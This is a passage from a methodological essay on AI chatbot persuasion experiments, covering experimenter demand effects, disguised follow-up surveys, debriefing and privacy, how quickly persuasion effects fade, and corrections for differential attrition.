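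The researchers then offered some participants 25 cents if their responses supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the offer increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points and the welfare effect by about 5, though the second increase was a borderline result. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, where people seemed less attentive, the offer made no detectable difference. At least some Mechanical Turk workers could therefore produce the expected result, but they didn't do so unless they were offered money for it.

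Some people may have worked out an experiment's purpose without being told. Mummolo and Peterson tested for this by checking whether people who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment behaved differently in the next. The treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger among those who had guessed correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the whole difference came from people trying to please the researcher, it would have raised an average effect of 18 points to only about 21.

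### Does this carry over to a long persuasive chat?

Participants in these surveys read only one version of a short text before answering a question, so they had to imagine the other version to work out which answer would help the researchers. Someone who reads about a dictatorship building nuclear weapons may not realise that the researchers hope to find more support for attacking it than for attacking a democracy. But after a persuasive chat, a participant who wants to help only has to move the slider towards the chatbot's side.

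Inattention also offers less protection against demand effects, because people have to write replies to the chatbot. Mummolo and Peterson argue that online surveys limit these effects partly because no researcher is present to give subtle cues. But a chatbot answers personally and may thank or compliment participants, who might then feel rude remaining unconvinced. Telling participants what the researchers expect might not measure this wish to please the chatbot rather than the researcher.

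The finding most likely to carry over to AI persuasion studies is that people who knew the hypothesis mostly didn't adjust their answers to support it. This makes it unlikely that demand effects explain all of a 10-point chatbot effect. It is much weaker evidence against a bias of 2 or 3 points, which is as large as some of the differences between AI models and prompting strategies.

Haaland and colleagues report that Roth and Wohlfart added demand treatments to their information provision experiment on recession forecasts and found only a moderate response. As of late 2026, no AI persuasion study appears to have used them. The nearest equivalent is the version of the conspiracy experiment in which participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning made no clear difference to the fall in belief, but it covered only the AI's aim, not what the researchers expected.

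Comparing open with covert persuasion doesn't isolate demand effects either. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert group also encountered far fewer arguments than the open group.

### Cheaper checks within one survey

Researchers who can't run several extra groups can make the study's purpose less obvious, reduce the pressure to give a particular answer, or look for signs that participants' desire to please the researcher affected the results.

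**Neutral framing.** One study of immigration attitudes truthfully told people that they would decide whether to authorise a donation to either a pro-immigrant or an anti-immigrant organisation. According to Haaland and colleagues, this made the researchers less likely to seem politically biased. A chatbot study could similarly tell participants, if true, that others will talk to chatbots with different views. The conversation itself may still seem biased.

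The wording of the final question can also lead participants to answer to please the researcher. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), the researchers tried to limit such answers by not drawing attention to how they varied the chatbot's persuasion. But after the chat, they asked people to "reassess" their opinion on public spending, which may suggest that it should have changed. Everyone talked to one of three chatbots and received the same request, so the wording is a bigger problem for measuring before-and-after changes than for comparing the chatbots.

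Telling people that there are no right or wrong answers may help, but de Quidt and colleagues' model implies that it usually removes only part of the bias, because participants weigh the reassurance against the clues they have already noticed about what the researcher wants.

Economists sometimes use a **cover task**, such as proofreading or summarising the information, to give people another explanation for why they are reading it. A chatbot study could ask participants to judge how clearly the chatbot explains things. Walter used a simpler distraction, asking people to describe their favourite holiday between the conversation and the final questions. None of these tasks hides the fact that the chatbot argued for one side for ten minutes. A cover task can also change how much people are persuaded if they read for clarity instead of thinking about the policy.

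Researchers can ask participants what they think the study was about. If people in both groups give similar guesses, or the guesses within each group vary widely, it is less likely that participants produced the result by trying to please the researcher. Haaland and colleagues describe a study that used a computer program to predict each participant's group from their guess. If the program does no better than chance, the guesses probably don't differ much between groups.

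In a chatbot study, the program would probably succeed just because one group discussed housing and the other discussed dogs. Asking participants directly which rating the researchers hoped for is more useful. A correct guess doesn't show that the person acted on it, though, and people may answer this question to please the researcher too. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly would be a mistake, because the persuasive chat makes correct guesses more likely, so the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The question should come last so that it doesn't affect other answers. For a similar reason, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants whether their partner was an AI. Most participants had several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones.

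**Anonymity.** People may answer more freely if nobody can link an answer to them, so some researchers measure policy support with anonymous online petitions. In an appendix, de Quidt and colleagues compare five experiments on sharing money that varied anonymity or the presence of a foreign researcher. Participants gave less under the more private or less conspicuous conditions in four experiments and more in one, and the average fall across all five was about 22 percent. But anonymity only removes the fear of being judged, so participants can still try to help the study succeed. People on Prolific are also already largely anonymous to the researchers.

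**List methods** hide each person's answer inside a count. Half of the treatment group and half of the control group see four unrelated statements and report how many they agree with, without saying which. Everyone else sees the same four plus "The government should cap rents". If the averages for the short and long lists are 2.0 and 2.5 in the control group, about 50 percent of that group support the cap. If they are 2.0 and 2.6 in the treatment group, about 60 percent do, so the chatbot raised support by about 10 percentage points.

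This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a list needs about 16 times as many people as a direct yes-or-no question to measure the effect equally well. Like anonymity, the privacy also doesn't stop participants who want to help the researchers, because they can add one to their count.

The **self-monitoring scale** is a questionnaire that measures how readily people adjust their behaviour to what a situation seems to call for. If the results come from participants trying to please the researcher, the treatment effect should be larger among people with high scores. Haaland and colleagues cite a study of light-bulb purchases that found no such pattern. Most studies, however, have samples too small to detect anything but a large difference. A larger effect among high scorers would also be ambiguous, because people who are alert to social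 cues may really be easier to persuade in conversation.

Researchers can have participants make real donations, as in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so that answering insincerely costs participants money. They can also use obfuscated follow-ups, in which they ask the question again in a survey that seems unrelated.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came close to randomising how obvious the purpose was. Before the chat, they showed some of their 1,500 British participants a card with either just an AI label or the label and the chatbot's instructions. Participants who saw the longer card read that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion and that it was instructed not to admit this. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the conversation. The chatbot had no information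 about which card anyone had seen.

| | No label | AI label | Label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Arguing back in one's head (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63 | 64 | 59 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

(The middle three rows are estimates for someone whose initial support was 50.)

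The label alone probably had so little effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98 percent correctly said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

If people had been raising their ratings only because they realised that someone wanted them to agree, reading the instructions should have made support rise more, but it halved the rise. This result counts against the simplest account of demand, but it has at least three possible explanations.

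People may have resisted more. They reported more silent counterarguments, and about twice as many used phrases such as "not convinced" in the chat. They answered the questions about counterarguments after the final rating, so some could have been explaining a decision they had already made, but they wrote the chat messages before the rating.

They may also have trusted the chatbot less, since a concealed aim is a good reason to discount what someone says. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides separate evidence that credibility matters. In that study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A message that portrayed the chatbot as politically biased reduced persuasion by 28 percent and led people to push back more.

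Alternatively, the demand effect may have changed direction. Researchers who display a prominent warning presumably want to know whether it works, so participants trying to help might now change their answers less. This could also explain some of the extra disagreement in the chat.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the card changed what people had reason to believe as well as what they might guess about the study. A demand treatment must not change sincere opinions, so the card doesn't qualify as one. We therefore can't treat the 6.8-point reduction as an estimate of demand or the remaining 6.3-point rise as an effect free of demand.

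A follow-up experiment could combine the two methods. After the chat, researchers would tell a random half of each group that they expect the conversation to have raised support, and tell the other half that they expect it to have had little effect. Suppose the statements move ratings by only 1 point in each group. If the statements are strong enough, demand could explain at most about 2 of the 6.8 points, and most of the reduction would have to come from resistance or lower trust.

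## Re-surveying people without revealing the link

Participants find it much harder to guess which answer the researchers hope for if they get the same question again weeks later, in a survey that seems to come from someone else. Economists call this second survey an obfuscated follow-up. It also shows whether the change in opinion lasted.

### The immigration experiment

Haaland and Roth (2019), in *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, used the method with 3,130 Americans. In the Mariel boatlift of 1980, a sudden wave of Cuban immigrants increased Miami's low-skilled workforce by 20 percent. Participants first guessed how this had affected local wages and unemployment over the next five years. The treatment group then read research evidence that immigration had not harmed the labour market. This raised support for low-skilled immigration by 0.14 standard deviations, a quarter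 of the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

To test whether demand effects explained this, Haaland and Roth surveyed participants again and disguised the connection in several ways:

- They sent a generic invitation email.
- They used a different consent form and a different survey layout.
- They began with questions on other topics, such as taxation and redistribution.
- They left the immigration questions until the end.

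Asking for age, income and other background details again also helps hide the link, because leaving them out would suggest that the researchers already have the answers.

The treatment group was still more supportive of immigration in the follow-up. The experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2017), a public register of economics experiments, records no relation between dropping out and being in the treatment group. But the entry covers the main sample of 3,130, so it doesn't show whether different kinds of people returned for the second survey.

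### Why the second survey reduces demand effects

In the follow-up, nobody receives a message and everyone answers the same questions. Some participants may still guess that the researchers favour immigration, but both groups have the same reasons to think so. Any resulting change in their answers should therefore be about the same in both groups and cancel out when the groups are compared.

This reasoning fails if participants recognise the link. Someone who remembers the chatbot also remembers which side it took, while someone from a control group that chatted about dogs has no such clue. If only the treatment group has an expectation to act on, the remaining bias is

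bias = share of the treatment group who recognise the link × average amount they add to please the researchers

Suppose the follow-up effect is 5 points, 20 percent of the treatment group recognise the survey, and demand adds 4 points to each of their answers. The bias is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. For demand to explain the whole effect, it would have to add 25 points to each of those answers, which is hard to believe. A rough estimate of how many people recognised the survey is therefore very useful.

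The simplest way to check whether participants noticed the link is to ask them, at the very end, what they think the survey was about and whether it reminded them of an earlier study. People who regularly take paid surveys have probably answered questions on immigration or housing before, so a "yes" is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if they mention a chatbot, or if "yes" is more common in the treatment group. Researchers shouldn't drop the people who recognised the link, because those most affected by the conversation may also remember it best.

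A stronger test is to randomise who gets the disguised survey. Half of each group would get it, and the other half would get an invitation that openly mentions the first study. If the treatment effect is 8 points with the open invitation and 5 points with the disguised one, knowing about the link adds about 3 points. If the two effects are equal, either knowing about the link makes no difference or everyone recognised it despite the disguise, so the researchers still need to ask participants whether they recognised it.

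### A chatbot that argues for the middle

Walter applied the method to AI persuasion in an experiment with 811 American adults in December 2024. Participants chose one of seven options for what the next US administration should do about Ukraine, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The midpoint was to keep the current level of support. Walter excluded everyone who chose it at the start, because the chatbot's task was to persuade participants to adopt that position.

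The remaining participants could talk to GPT-4o for six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot had one list of arguments for people who wanted less support for Ukraine and another for people who wanted more. In the control group, it also discussed Ukraine but backed up what the participant already thought.

The outcome was the distance from the midpoint, so moving from 7 to 5 and moving from 1 to 3 both count as a fall of 2 points. Distance fell by 0.39 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.068. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.52 points. Most people in both groups didn't move:

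| Change in distance from the midpoint | Treatment group (393 people) | Control group (418 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved closer | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Stayed at the same distance | 62.6% | 84.2% |
| Moved further away | 4.6% | 6.7% |

In January 2025, Walter invited the same people to another survey on Prolific, under a different researcher account name. The new survey had a different header, layout and colour scheme, and extra questions to hide its purpose. On average, people completed it 29 days after the first survey, and 70.1 percent of the original sample took part.

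The effect was still statistically significant. Walter shows its size only in a chart, however, and states neither the estimate nor its standard error. The other figures allow a rough calculation of how small it could have been. About 569 people returned. If their answers varied as much as in the first survey, the standard error would be

0.068 × √(811 / 569) ≈ 0.08

An effect of about 0.16 points would then be just large enough to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the chatbot's effect could have shrunk by more than half. The chart's caption gives a stricter significance level of 0.1 percent, but it's unclear whether this applies to both surveys. If it does, the follow-up effect was at least about 0.27 points, or roughly 70 percent of the original. The experiment therefore shows that some of the effect lasted for a month, but not how much.

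Walter found nearly the same immediate effect among the people who returned as in the full sample, so they were not unusually persuadable.

### Could something other than persuasion explain the result?

The control chatbot supported people's existing opinions, so it may have pushed some of them away from the midpoint and made the treatment look more effective. Judging by the table, this appears to have contributed little to the measured effect. Only 28 people in the control group moved further away, and if each moved by one point, they raised the group's average distance by about 0.07 points. Without that increase, the effect would still be about 0.32.

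The table can't show how many people an open discussion would have moved towards the middle. The control chatbot's agreement could also have created a demand effect. A participant whose chatbot keeps agreeing may conclude that the researchers want the answer to stay the same, while one in the treatment group may conclude that they want it to change. An off-topic chat would have avoided the first expectation. Recognising the study in the follow-up could have revived either expectation, so recognition matters more here than in a study with an off-topic control group.

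Walter doesn't report checking whether people recognised the study, and the outcome question made recognition easier. Participants had already answered it twice, and its seven options are full sentences with distinctive wording, such as "should support with whatever it takes to help Ukraine win". But repeating the question word for word lets researchers compare the two effects on the same scale. As a compromise, researchers could give a random half of the returning participants the original question and the other half a new one, such as how many billions of dollars the government should spend on aid.

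The midpoint is also an unusually easy answer for a participant who wants to comply. On a 0–100 scale, they would have to decide how far to move. Here, the chatbot had instructions to say early on that keeping the current level of support was the best option, which is almost exactly the wording of answer 4. It also had instructions to end the conversation only once it was clear that the participant would choose that answer. Afterwards, 7.5 times as many people chose the midpoint in the treatment group as in the control group. We would expect this if the arguments had convinced people, but also if people were picking the answer the chatbot had recommended.

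Walter replies that the "right" answer wasn't obvious, because participants could think the researchers would admire either open-mindedness or resistance. This is a fair point about pleasing the researchers, but it doesn't cover people who were being polite to the chatbot. Walter also argues that the immediate effect, about 0.42 standard deviations, is more than three times the average demand effect of 0.13 that de Quidt and colleagues reported. But when de Quidt and colleagues used strongly worded statements, people asked for higher answers and people asked for lower ones differed by as much as one standard deviation in some tasks. The size of the effect is therefore weaker evidence than the follow-up, in which no chatbot was present to recommend an answer.

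The experiment makes it unlikely that people were only being polite for a few minutes. It would be much more convincing with a published follow-up estimate, a check for recognition, and a second question that had no obvious middle answer.

### What a follow-up can't settle

The method is most informative when the effect persists in the follow-up survey. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 12 points and the effect is zero a month later. They may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted without ever changing their minds. Or they may have sincerely agreed with the chatbot, then forgotten its arguments or heard better ones. Both explanations fit the results equally well, so researchers need evidence from the first survey, for instance from demand treatments, to tell them apart.

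When an effect fades only partly, experimenter demand in the first survey also makes persuasion look less durable than it is. If the effect drops from 12 points to 5, people seem to have kept 42 percent of it. But if 3 of the original 12 points came from demand, the sincere effect was 9 points and people kept 56 percent.

An effect that lasts until the second survey can also have started with insincere answers, because people like to be consistent. Consistency bias tends to mute effects within a single survey, but it can inflate them between two surveys. Someone who moved from 30 to 60 to please the researchers may remember answering 60 and give the same answer a month later, even if they don't notice that the surveys are connected. They may also have come to think of 60 as their real opinion.

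A long gap and a differently worded question make this less likely. Researchers could also skip the rating straight after the conversation for a random half of participants. These people would have no new answer to be consistent with, so if the follow-up effect is about as large among them as among the others, consistency can't explain much of it. This makes the estimate of the immediate effect less precise, because only half the sample gives that rating.

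### Consent, debriefing and privacy

An obfuscated follow-up only works if participants don't know that it is connected to the first survey, which they might well want to know. Researchers can limit the concealment by sending a generic invitation that leaves out the connection, rather than lying with a sentence like "This study is unrelated to any other." Sending the invitation from a different account is somewhere between omission and lying, since participants may reasonably infer that a different researcher is asking.

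The first consent form can prepare people for linked surveys without revealing the link. It might say that the researchers may invite them to further studies, may link their answers, and will explain any connections by a certain date. Most people won't remember that sentence a month later. Those who object can decline at the start, although this could make the sample less representative.

Deciding when to debrief participants, which means telling them what the study was about and correcting anything misleading, is harder. In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of the first survey. This is the safest option for participants, but it reveals what the researchers are studying, so they can easily recognise a later survey on the same policy. The debrief may also weaken the persuasion, in which case the follow-up would measure the combined effect of the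 conversation and the debrief.

Waiting until after the follow-up avoids this, but it means people spend weeks believing what the AI told them, and they may repeat it to friends or act on it. This may be acceptable when the AI argues for a common opinion with accurate facts, but it is much harder to defend when a chatbot invents evidence for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues had their chatbot correct its false claims in a second conversation, after which belief in the theory fell below its original level. A study that corrects people this promptly cannot measure how long the uncorrected effect lasts.

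Several features of Walter's experiment made waiting less risky. Participants knew in advance that they would have a political conversation with an AI. Walter ran the experiment after the 2024 election, so it couldn't affect the result. The treatment chatbot argued for the most popular option, measured before Walter excluded the people who chose it, and Walter checked the facts in its arguments. The control chatbot had to find its own facts to support each participant's view, so it may have been more likely to mislead people. Walter obtained ethical approval from the German Association for Experimental Economics, but reports no debrief for either group.

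A delayed debrief also has to reach people who never return for the follow-up. In Walter's study, about 240 people did not return and would have missed an explanation on the follow-up's last page. Researchers should instead send the debrief to everyone who took the first survey, and let them withdraw their data once they know how the two surveys were connected.

Linking the surveys also creates a privacy problem. Until the follow-up is over, the researchers have to keep an identifier that links each participant to their political opinions and everything they typed to the chatbot. People sometimes mention their health, job or family when they explain their views. The researchers should therefore store the file that connects the two surveys separately from the transcripts, and delete it once they have matched the answers. They should also delete any background details they collected only to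 make the second survey look unrelated.

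## Measuring how fast the effect fades

Researchers can also use a second survey, disguised or not, to measure how much of the effect is left. The usual summary is the retention share:

retention share = effect at follow-up / immediate effect among the same people

If a conversation moves people by 12 points on the day and the effect a month later is 3 points, the retention share is 25 percent.

### Choosing the dates and the people

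Economists usually follow up one to eight weeks after giving people the information, according to Haaland and colleagues. By then, any anchoring on a number has worn off, and people are less likely to repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent. A longer gap is a harder test of persistence, but fewer people take part in the follow-up. The experiments Haaland and colleagues review include one with a follow-up after a year and another after two years.

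The best date for a follow-up survey depends on what the result is for. A campaign that contacts voters on the last weekend before an election needs to know how much of the effect remains after a few days. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots could change public opinion permanently needs a follow-up after many months. Even then, an early survey is useful, because researchers who return only after six months and find no effect can't tell whether it lasted a day or five months.

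Each extra survey may remind people of the conversation, which could make the effect last longer. To avoid this, researchers can randomly assign half the participants to return after two weeks and the other half after two months.

The retention share should be calculated using the same people at both dates. Suppose the immediate effect is 12 points among all 1,000 participants, but only 9 points among the 600 who later return. If the effect at follow-up is 4.5 points, those 600 people kept 50 percent of their immediate effect. Dividing by 12 instead gives 37.5 percent, which makes the effect look less durable only because the immediate effect includes people who didn't return. The share is also a ratio of two uncertain estimates and can exceed 100 percent by chance, so researchers should report both effects in points as well.

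### How long ordinary information lasts

Haaland and colleagues compare immediate learning rates with those at follow-up:

| Belief | Delay | Immediate learning rate | Learning rate at follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a recession | 2 weeks | 0.32 | 0.13 | 41% |
| US government debt | 4 weeks | 0.62 | 0.21 | 34% |
| Cost of living in a city | 5 weeks | 0.88 | 0.75 | 85% |
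| Future house price growth | 2 months | 0.18 | 0.13 | 72% |
| US inflation, after reading statistics | 2 months | 0.84 | 0.36 | 43% |
| Future house price growth, with a choice of source | 4 months | 0.38 | 0.17 | 45% |
| Inflation, as expected by firms | 6 months | 0.66 | 0 | 0% |

Most effects weakened over time, but a longer delay did not always mean more fading. People kept 41 percent of what they learned about recessions after two weeks, and 72 percent of what they learned about house prices after two months. This may be partly because some information goes out of date. A recession forecast becomes less useful once newer forecasts appear, so someone who stops relying on it may be reasoning well. The cost of living in a city changes slowly, so people have little reason to abandon an accurate figure after five weeks.

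### AI follow-ups, from two weeks to ten months

#### Two weeks

Several studies have found little or no fading after two weeks, but their estimates are imprecise. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The effect was 0.187 scale points both immediately and after 14 days, and the paper gives a retention share of 1.02. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the change between the two dates runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

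In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot guided British participants through a role-play in which they imagined being a refugee. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, this raised support for refugees by 7.7 points immediately and 5.9 points two weeks later, a retention share of about 77 percent. Support for refugee policies was 7.6 points higher at first and 9.6 points higher at follow-up, a share of about 126 percent. But the confidence interval for the 9.6-point effect runs from 0.7 to 18.5 points, and neither follow-up effect was statistically significant after a correction for testing several chatbots. To avoid priming and consistency bias, the researchers did not ask about attitudes before the conversation, which made the estimates less precise.

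In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot encouraged some participants to judge more strictly. Their average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition stayed at about 5.4. Because the two conditions started more than 2 points apart, the control ratings don't show how much such low ratings would have risen without the chatbot.

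#### One to two months

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o about British politics. The retention share was 36 percent for one set of conversations and 42 percent for another. These shares are close to the 34 percent found after four weeks in the US debt experiment, although that experiment measured a belief and Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes.

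Lin and colleagues returned to their American voters more than a month later and reported that slightly more than a third of the effect remained. They used this equation, where the three ratings come from before the conversation, right after it and the follow-up:

third − first = b0 + b1 × (second − first) + b2 × first + error

They interpret b1 as the share of the immediate change that lasted. For candidate preference it was 0.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. They defend this method by arguing that comparing the two groups at follow-up often misses an effect that has shrunk. Across 400 simulated scenarios, the effect was significant in 41 percent with the group comparison and in 85 percent with the equation.

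However, the equation relates changes within individuals and makes no use of the random assignment. Suppose a conversation persuades nobody. Each person has a settled opinion, and their three ratings scatter around it at random, so that any two have a correlation of 0.8. The second rating then helps predict the third, because two ratings reveal a settled opinion better than one does. In this case

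b1 = 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.44

This looks like substantial persistence, even though the conversation had no effect. The simulations couldn't reveal the problem because they treated every change between the first two ratings as an effect of the conversation. The distortion in the real data may be smaller, since people who answer twice within minutes tend to repeat their first answer.

Comparing the randomised groups avoids this problem. By that method, 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. At follow-up, the chatbots still had a statistically significant effect on the probability of voting for Harris (3.0 points, 0.4 to 5.5), but not on the probability of voting for Trump (0.04 points, −2.6 to 2.6).

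The conspiracy experiments produced the most durable result. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the first experiment reduced belief by 16.8 points relative to an off-topic chat. Belief differed from its level right after the conversation by 0.6 points ten days later and by 0.03 points two months later. One possible reason is that people rarely hear new arguments about an old conspiracy theory but keep hearing about taxes and housing.

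These figures come from the original paper, which *Science* later marked with an expression of concern. Meagan Phelan, the journal's communications director, said that the analysis had not followed the screening rules described in the paper, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment. Their summary still reports that the effect remained after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

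#### Five to ten months

The longest follow-up is the one that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in September 2026 for their comparison of AI and human persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the three attitude studies, 2,782 rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the effects were:

| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (95% confidence interval) |
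|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead over humans shrank to 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 14 percent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans' effect. These shares are weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the interval for humans extends to 1.9 points, which would be 26 percent of their original effect.

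In a separate study, the AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

The researchers didn't preregister the follow-up's design or analysis. They contacted everyone in the same month, so the delay depended on which study people had joined. It was typically ten months for people who met debaters or Prolific workers and five months for those who met canvassers. Comparing the two delays wouldn't show how the effect faded, because the persuaders differed too.

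### Why one rate of decay doesn't fit

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same proportion every month. If a share s remains after one month, the share after t months is sᵗ. With s = 0.40, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, the half-life is

ln(0.5) / ln(0.40) ≈ 0.76 months

or about 23 days. After ten months, the remaining share would be

0.40¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or 0.01 percent. An effect of 12.9 points would have fallen to about a thousandth of a point. Even after five months, only 1 percent would be left. The observed 1.9 points are about 15 percent of the original effect.

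A constant decay rate calculated from the later result also fails to match the one-month result. If 15 percent of the effect remains after ten months, the half-life is about 3.7 months, and 83 percent should remain after one month. In the 2025 experiments, about half that much remained.

One explanation is that part of the effect fades quickly and the rest lasts. Another is that the studies used different AI models, issues and participants, and perhaps the effect in the 2026 study faded at a constant but slower rate. That study measured attitudes only immediately after the conversations and at one later date, so its results can't rule this out.

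Separating these explanations takes at least three measurements of the same people after the conversation, one immediately and two later. Each curve below passes through 40 percent after one month:

| Months since conversation | Constant rate | Fast fall towards a lasting 15% | Fast fall to a lasting 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% | 40% |
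| 4 | 3% | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 15% | 40% |

The third date should be when the curves are far apart. If the original effect was 12 points, the first two curves differ by only about 0.8 points after two months, but by 1.6 points after four. Three dates are enough to reject a constant rate. Testing the middle curve takes a fourth, because that curve has two unknowns (the lasting share and the speed of the fall) and can be adjusted to fit both follow-ups exactly.

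These curves describe averages, so if 15 percent of the initial change lasts, everyone may have kept a little of it, or a few people may have kept all of theirs.

### When different people drop out

Differential attrition occurs when different kinds or numbers of people drop out of the treatment and control groups. It can make an effect appear at follow-up when there is none.

Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom rate a policy at 70 and half at 30. The conversation has had no lasting effect, so both groups average 50. Everyone in the control group returns. In the treatment group, 20 of the 50 opponents found the chatbot irritating and ignore the second invitation. The average among the 80 who return is

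(50 × 70 + 30 × 30) / 80 = 55

and the chatbot appears to have had a lasting effect of 5 points.

**Reweighting** corrects this if researchers know from the first survey who opposed the policy. They count each returning opponent in the treatment group as 50/30, or about 1.67 people, which brings the average back to 50. This works only if the opponents who returned resemble those who didn't. If the missing opponents had turned further against the policy, reweighting would still overstate support.

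**Bounds** require less knowledge about the people who left. In the example, 100 percent of the control group returned but only 80 percent of the treatment group. Researchers can remove 20 people from the control group to make the return rates equal, first choosing those with the lowest ratings and then those with the highest:

lower bound = 55 − (50 × 70 + 30 × 30) / 80 = 55 − 55 = 0

upper bound = 55 − (30 × 70 + 50 × 30) / 80 = 55 − 45 = 10

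The effect among people who would return whichever group they were in then lies between 0 and 10 points, a range that includes the true value of zero. This procedure, called Lee bounds, assumes that the conversation made some people less likely to return and nobody more likely. The bounds become very wide when return rates differ a lot between the groups.

A third approach is to assume that everyone who dropped out went back to their original opinion. When Lin and colleagues assumed this about the 16 percent of participants who didn't return, their estimate of the retained share fell from 34 to 25 percent. In the first conspiracy experiment, 14 percent didn't complete the follow-up, and under the same assumption the estimated effect was 12.7 points. The assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because some dropouts may have moved past their original opinion in the opposite direction.

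In the September 2026 follow-up, people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human were about equally likely to return. The kinds of people who returned could still have differed between the two groups, so Hackenburg and colleagues also used reweighting and bounds, and the AI's lead over humans remained. These checks support the 1.5-point lead more directly than the 1.9-point effect, which also depends on who returned from the control group.

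### Why the effect fades

The effect may fade because people forget the arguments, meet good counter-arguments later, or return to their usual answer. The last can happen even if they remember everything the chatbot wrote. Just after spending ten minutes on the benefits of a policy, people rate it with those benefits foremost in their minds, but a few days later they weigh it as they always have.

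The size of the drop is the same in all three cases, but other data can help separate them.

To test for forgetting, researchers can ask people what they remember, and give a random half of each group a short reminder of the chatbot's main arguments before the final rating. Suppose that without a reminder, the effect has fallen from 12 points to 3. If the reminder raises ratings by 5 points in the treatment group and 1 point in the control group, the effect with a reminder is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 points. The extra 4 points suggest that people had stopped thinking about the arguments without rejecting them. The control group needs the reminder too, because the arguments may persuade people who have never seen them. The memory questions are needed to tell forgetting from a return to the usual answer, since a reminder could also bring back arguments that people remembered but no longer had in mind.

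A survey after one or two days also helps show why the effect fades. If people can still list the arguments but their ratings are already back where they started, forgetting can't be the main reason.

Counter-arguments should matter most on issues that are often in the news. Researchers can compare how fast the effect fades on prominent and obscure issues, or ask people what they have read since the conversation. Neither method randomly assigns who sees counter-arguments, so it is better to show the opposing case to a random half of each group a week later. Costello and colleagues came close to this when their chatbot rebutted its own arguments for a conspiracy theory and more than reversed the effect. This shows that a rebuttal can undo persuasion, but it doesn't show whether people come across one in ordinary life. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the effects of brief interventions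 often fade because people return to their everyday social lives, where friends and family may supply counter-arguments or revive old habits of thought.

Why the effect fades matters for predicting AI's influence. If it fades because people forget, a chatbot they use every day could keep reminding them. If it fades because they encounter counter-arguments, the effect depends on what else they read and whom they talk to.

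### What persistence says about demand effects

If an effect lasts, that is evidence that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) makes this argument about chatbots that defended either moral rules or judging actions by their consequences. The changes were still detectable after two weeks, and the paper concludes that people had internalised the arguments. But two weeks is short enough that some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

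An effect that is still there after five to ten months is stronger evidence that people weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues write that effects lasting this long are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Their argument applies to the 1.9 points that remained, not to the 11 points that had disappeared.

A smaller remaining effect is easier to explain by participants recognizing the study and answering to please the researchers. Participants rated the same three statements on each issue they had discussed, so some may have remembered the conversation. If 20 percent did, each would have had to add 9.5 points to produce an average of 1.9, which is a lot but not impossible. The comparison with human persuaders, who had argued for the same policies, makes this explanation less likely, because the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is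 hard to attribute to recognition unless people remembered the AI conversations better.

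## Comparing effects across political groups

An average effect can hide large differences between groups. Readers of AI persuasion studies often want to know whether one political side is easier to persuade than the other, but comparing how many points each side moved can easily give the wrong answer.

### Equal learning can produce unequal shifts

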